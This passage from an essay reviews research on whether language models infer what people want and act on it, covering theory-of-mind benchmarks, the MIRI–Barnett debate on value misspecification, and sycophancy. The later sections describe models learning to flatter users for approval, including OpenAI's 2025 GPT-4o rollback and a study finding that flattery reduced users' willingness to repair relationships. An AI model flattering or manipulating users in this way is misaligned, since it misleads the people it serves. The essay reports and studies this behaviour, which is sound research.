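Researchers could still test the simpler cases. They could ask people to choose, give them some relevant facts, let them choose again, and score a model on how well it predicts the second choice from the first. This would at least show whether models can tell which desires depend on a mistake.

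### What people leave out of their writing

Economists distinguish between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their choices imply). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that stated preferences tend to reflect people's ideals, intentions, or socially acceptable answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that people's stated and revealed preferences differ systematically. Text contains some records of what people did, but a lot more of what they say about themselves. Someone who learned about human diets only from people's written New Year's plans would think people eat more healthily than they do.

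The gap can be large even when nobody has a reason to pretend. Qiu and colleagues asked their 500 real users to state their preferences about flights and then choose flights that fit them. Only 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences, compared with 33% for random picks. Some of the mismatch may come from the researchers' formula, which reduces each person's preferences to four ratings, but people probably also find it hard to apply their own priorities to a list of flights.

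Ellis and Huang found that the problem was mostly what people wrote, not language itself. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's earlier choices, those instructions predicted the person's new choices 73% of the time, almost as well as the earlier choices did. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged only 239. Participants were also poor judges of which source of information would work better for their AI. Among those for whom it made a difference, only 56% picked the better source, which isn't clearly better than chance.

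The difference between written instructions and choices was only three points, but lotteries are a mild test. We expect people's words and actions to differ most when temptation or embarrassment is involved, and lotteries involve neither.

Words can also reveal reasons that a choice alone doesn't. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), which introduced the flight task, had a model learn from what users said when they asked for a flight. A customer who says "the early one, please" picks a flight and gives a reason, whereas someone who just clicks on it might have chosen it for its price.

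A more basic problem is that some people write far more than others, so a model's estimate of what most people want may instead reflect what most writers want. Text on the internet over-represents people who are educated, online and fluent in a widely used language, and among them, people with strong opinions. Small children and people who can't read leave almost no written record of what they want, and the Nicaraguan homesigners have probably left no text at all.

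Evidence about an individual can correct this bias for some preferences. If a model wrongly assumes that a customer cares mainly about price, a few expensive bookings should change its estimate, provided that it updates properly. The bias is more worrying when it affects what the model counts as a mistake. If Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, a model trained mostly on American explanations may treat an Indian customer's considered choice as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that observing more of the customer's choices won't by itself correct this.

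## Whether knowing what people want leads to acting on it

Suppose an assistant has worked out that a customer cares more about arriving rested than about saving money. It may still ignore this and book the cheap overnight flight with two stops, or use it to sell her a lounge membership she doesn't need. Inferring her preferences more accurately wouldn't necessarily prevent either failure, and it might make the membership easier to sell.

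### Mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models answered three questions about each story. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? Each question has two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model can't rely on such verbs.

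Here are the percentages that some of the models got right:

| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether her action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o nearly always correctly answered that characters like Mary were unaware of the problem. But about half the time it predicted that they would act as if they knew, and it usually called their actual behaviour unreasonable. Its score of 15% on judging behaviour is too low to come from guessing. It seems to have answered from the condition of the crisps rather than from what Mary believed, much as three-year-olds answer from the location of Maxi's chocolate. Unlike GPT-4o, three-year-olds also tend to get the question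 about Maxi's belief wrong.

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped only a little. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned about the danger without considering that the neighbour could see only the toolbox, and concluded that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control.

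One could object that "was that reasonable?" sounds like a question about whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three of the models, and none scored above 30%.

A reminder made much more difference. When the researchers put a model's own answer about the character's awareness into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judging it. Most of this model's errors had come from not drawing on an inference it could already make. GPT-4o improved too, from 50% to 83% on predictions and from 15% to 42% on judgements, but it still faulted most of the characters even when the prompt said that they didn't know.

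Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Showing it an answered question from the same family of scenarios raised that accuracy to 66% but lowered its score on judgements from 26% to 14%, so the example didn't teach it a general habit of considering what people know.

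The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Gu and colleagues' own scores for the same Llama model were 88% and 39%, perhaps because the two teams scored answers differently. On another benchmark, Saxena and colleagues found gaps of at most 8.5 points, and one model had no gap. Newer models don't always do better, since GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both kinds of applied question. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

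### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models only measure whether a model can answer questions about what someone like Mary will do. They call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. In people, we usually assume the two go together.

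The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. Anyone who notices should win nearly every round. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 correctly predicted the opponent's move 96.8% of the time but played little better than someone choosing at random.

The researchers measured this with regret, the number of points a player loses per round compared with the best possible play. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Perfect play earns 1 point a round and random play earns 0 on average, so random play has a regret of 1. Llama 2's regret was 0.97. If it had simply played the move that beats its own prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05. (Random play is a sound defence against a clever opponent, but this one always played rock, or always paper, or always scissors.)

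When told what the opponent was about to do, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 still lost 0.24 points a round. A simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the game lost only 0.08.

A model can also respond well to opponents whose moves it predicts poorly when asked. One 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had a regret of just 0.07 against opponents who never changed their move, although it predicted those moves correctly only 64% of the time. Its regret rose to 0.91 against opponents who responded to its play. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither predicting well nor responding well implies the other, which seems right for these models. But those models are now old, and in the repeated games that Sohail and colleagues studied, GPT-5 adapted to sophisticated opponents better than people did.

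Cooperation is closer to what an assistant does. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put teams of agents in a simulated house, where they had different information, could enter different rooms and could send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers asked each agent what another knew, such as what state the other agent thought the fridge was in. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-5.4 answered 44.2% of these questions correctly but completed the task in only 3.3% of attempts.

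Much of this apparent gap between knowing and doing may come from how the researchers built the test. They generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both task completion and questions about beliefs, and Gemini Pro scored higher on task completion (39.2%) than on the questions (27.5%). Completing a task also takes many correct steps, compared with one for a question. The kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages. When Juneja and colleagues examined a sample of failures, they traced 93% to problems such as withholding information a partner needed or ignoring what a partner was unable to do.

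*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations, including counselling sessions. Most could identify a speaker's mental state at least 80% of the time. But when given only a description of that state and asked to choose which of four conversations would follow, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro got about 83%, so the failure isn't inherent to language models. The task is also rather unnatural, since people seldom have to predict a conversation without hearing any of it. Human checkers disagreed so often about the right continuation that the researchers discarded almost half the questions.

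### Honest children who learned to lie

All these tests measure whether a model uses what it knows about other people, but not what it uses that knowledge for. An experiment with children shows why the purpose matters.

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) studied three-year-olds in China who had not yet learned to deceive. The children played a game in which they hid a sweet in one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked in the cup the child named. She kept the sweet if she found it. Otherwise, the child kept it (Jefferson Public Radio, *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?*, 2015). The 42 children told the truth in all ten rounds and lost the sweet every time (Association for Psychological Science, *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*).

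Some of the children then had six sessions of theory-of-mind training, which included false-belief tasks. The others had six sessions about physical concepts. When they played again about two weeks after the first game, the children with theory-of-mind training lied in about six rounds out of ten, compared with fewer than two for the others. The difference lasted for more than a month. (Press accounts say the researchers assigned the children to groups at random, while the paper describes matching the groups.)

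The training probably didn't make the children greedier. They already wanted the sweet, and were dismayed when the experimenter took it. They seem to have been honest at first partly because they didn't understand that saying something false could make her believe it. Once they understood this, they could use it to get the sweet. Because a bluff in a game does little harm, we can't conclude that the children would lie to their friends, but the result does show that understanding minds doesn't by itself make a child considerate.

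Children can also use the same understanding to help others. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that false-belief understanding was related to telling lies that helped someone else among 109 children aged three to five. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) gave children aged nine and ten conversation-based training in more advanced theory of mind. The trained children became more likely than a control group to tell polite lies, such as pretending to like a disappointing present, but the effect had faded six months later.

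It is less clear which part of understanding minds matters most for lying. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that people want different things went on to lie more, but false-belief understanding did not predict later lying. This seems to conflict with the training experiment, though a skill can help children lie without predicting which of them will. The study suggests that knowing what others want may help children lie as much as knowing what others believe.

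### Understanding values and pursuing them

A similar distinction lies behind a long dispute about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years, often used examples of machines that did what people said and not what they meant. In a 2017 talk, MIRI researcher Nate Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. An essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and does so by throwing her out.

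When GPT-4 was released, it easily understood that people who want their mothers out of a burning building want them out alive. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about the problem. MIRI's defenders replied that they had always expected AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it pursue them.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, takes a position between these. Barnett agrees that MIRI never predicted that AI would fail to understand what people value, but argues that it expected two other things to be hard:

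1. obtaining a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would
2. making an AI pursue outcomes that score well

The function requires more than understanding, because an AI that understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. We also need to be able to get the answers from it. Barnett argues that we can more or less do this by asking GPT-4 whether an outcome is good. So one of the two problems has turned out easier than MIRI expected, even if GPT-4 doesn't care about human values at all.

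MIRI's side replies that an AI might work out exactly what its developers intended and have no reason to do it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda draws an analogy with human evolution. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but learning this doesn't make them give up contraceptives. MIRI's Rob Bensinger made a related argument about timing. Programmers have to give an AI its goals before it is clever enough to explain human values to them. If they get the goals wrong, the AI will keep following them even after it understands the mistake.

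Barnett uses Bensinger's argument against him. The AI in it cares a great deal about the goal it was given, but the programmers wrote that goal badly, so the problem is with the function. Soares also warned in 2016 that, even with a model of a person, extracting that person's preferences safely would be hard. I think Barnett is probably right that MIRI treated both problems as hard, though Soares has also said that most of the difficulty lies in pointing an AI at any goal at all. Barnett adds that what people thought ten years ago matters less than whether their current arguments are right.

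The two sides agree on the main point, which is that language models understand a great deal about what people value, but that this doesn't show the models care about it. Both also think an AI has to learn human values, because nobody could write them all down. They disagree about how much of the original difficulty remains.

That depends partly on how good the function has to be. Barnett thinks the judgement of an average person is a fair standard, since Yudkowsky's essay was about capturing the judgements *you* would make. But a function can be good enough for answering questions and still be dangerous as a target, because a powerful AI that searches for the outcomes with the highest scores will tend to find ones the function scores too highly.

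The mouldy crisps are a small example of how such a function can go wrong. GPT-4, the model Barnett was writing about, misjudged a reasonable action in about four out of five stories. An AI that relied on its judgments would blame people for not knowing things they had no way of knowing. Later models make this mistake less often. But we can already see in current models what happens when training optimizes for an imperfect measure of what people want, because developers train them on people's approval.

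### How approval can teach flattery

A base model can continue a text in the voice of a good doctor or a con artist, and knowing what people want helps it do both. Post-training on people's ratings can make responses like the doctor's more likely. If people prefer answers that meet their real needs, a model that uses what it knows about those needs will get better ratings, and training will make it more likely to act on that knowledge.

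The Llama 2 results hint at this. At all three sizes, the version trained for chat predicted its opponent's moves slightly less well than the base version but lost fewer points to that opponent. The differences in points were within the margin of error, so they could be due to chance.

Training on ratings strengthens whatever earns a good rating, though, and people like to hear that they are right. Suppose users approve of 80% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that don't, and that they are right half the time. An accurate model will agree with them half the time, so it will win approval 65% of the time. A model that always agrees will win it 80% of the time. To do this, it needs to know what each user thinks, so training on approval gives it a reason to get better at working that out and then repeating it back. (The percentages are invented. Users also notice some mistakes,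 which pushes the other way, but few people check whether their poem is really as good as the model says.)

Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. The best-known case in a deployed model began in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward that was keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

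The update combined several changes, so this isn't a clean experiment. OpenAI also noted that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that memory did so in general. We would expect such cases if a model used its knowledge of people to please them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides controlled evidence that people reward flattery. The 11 leading models it tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also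 rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

The study shows that these ratings would favour the responses that made people less willing to make up with each other. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, so they didn't measure how much flattery such training would produce.

A flattering model is responding to something people want. Someone who asks about a business plan wants the plan to succeed and also wants to hear that it is good. A thumbs-up given right after the answer mostly measures whether she liked what she heard. Developers could instead ask her months later whether the advice helped, but that is slower and more expensive, and by then she may have other reasons to be pleased or annoyed. They could also have the advice judged by experts, who would have no personal stake in the plan but would know less about what she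 hoped to get from it.
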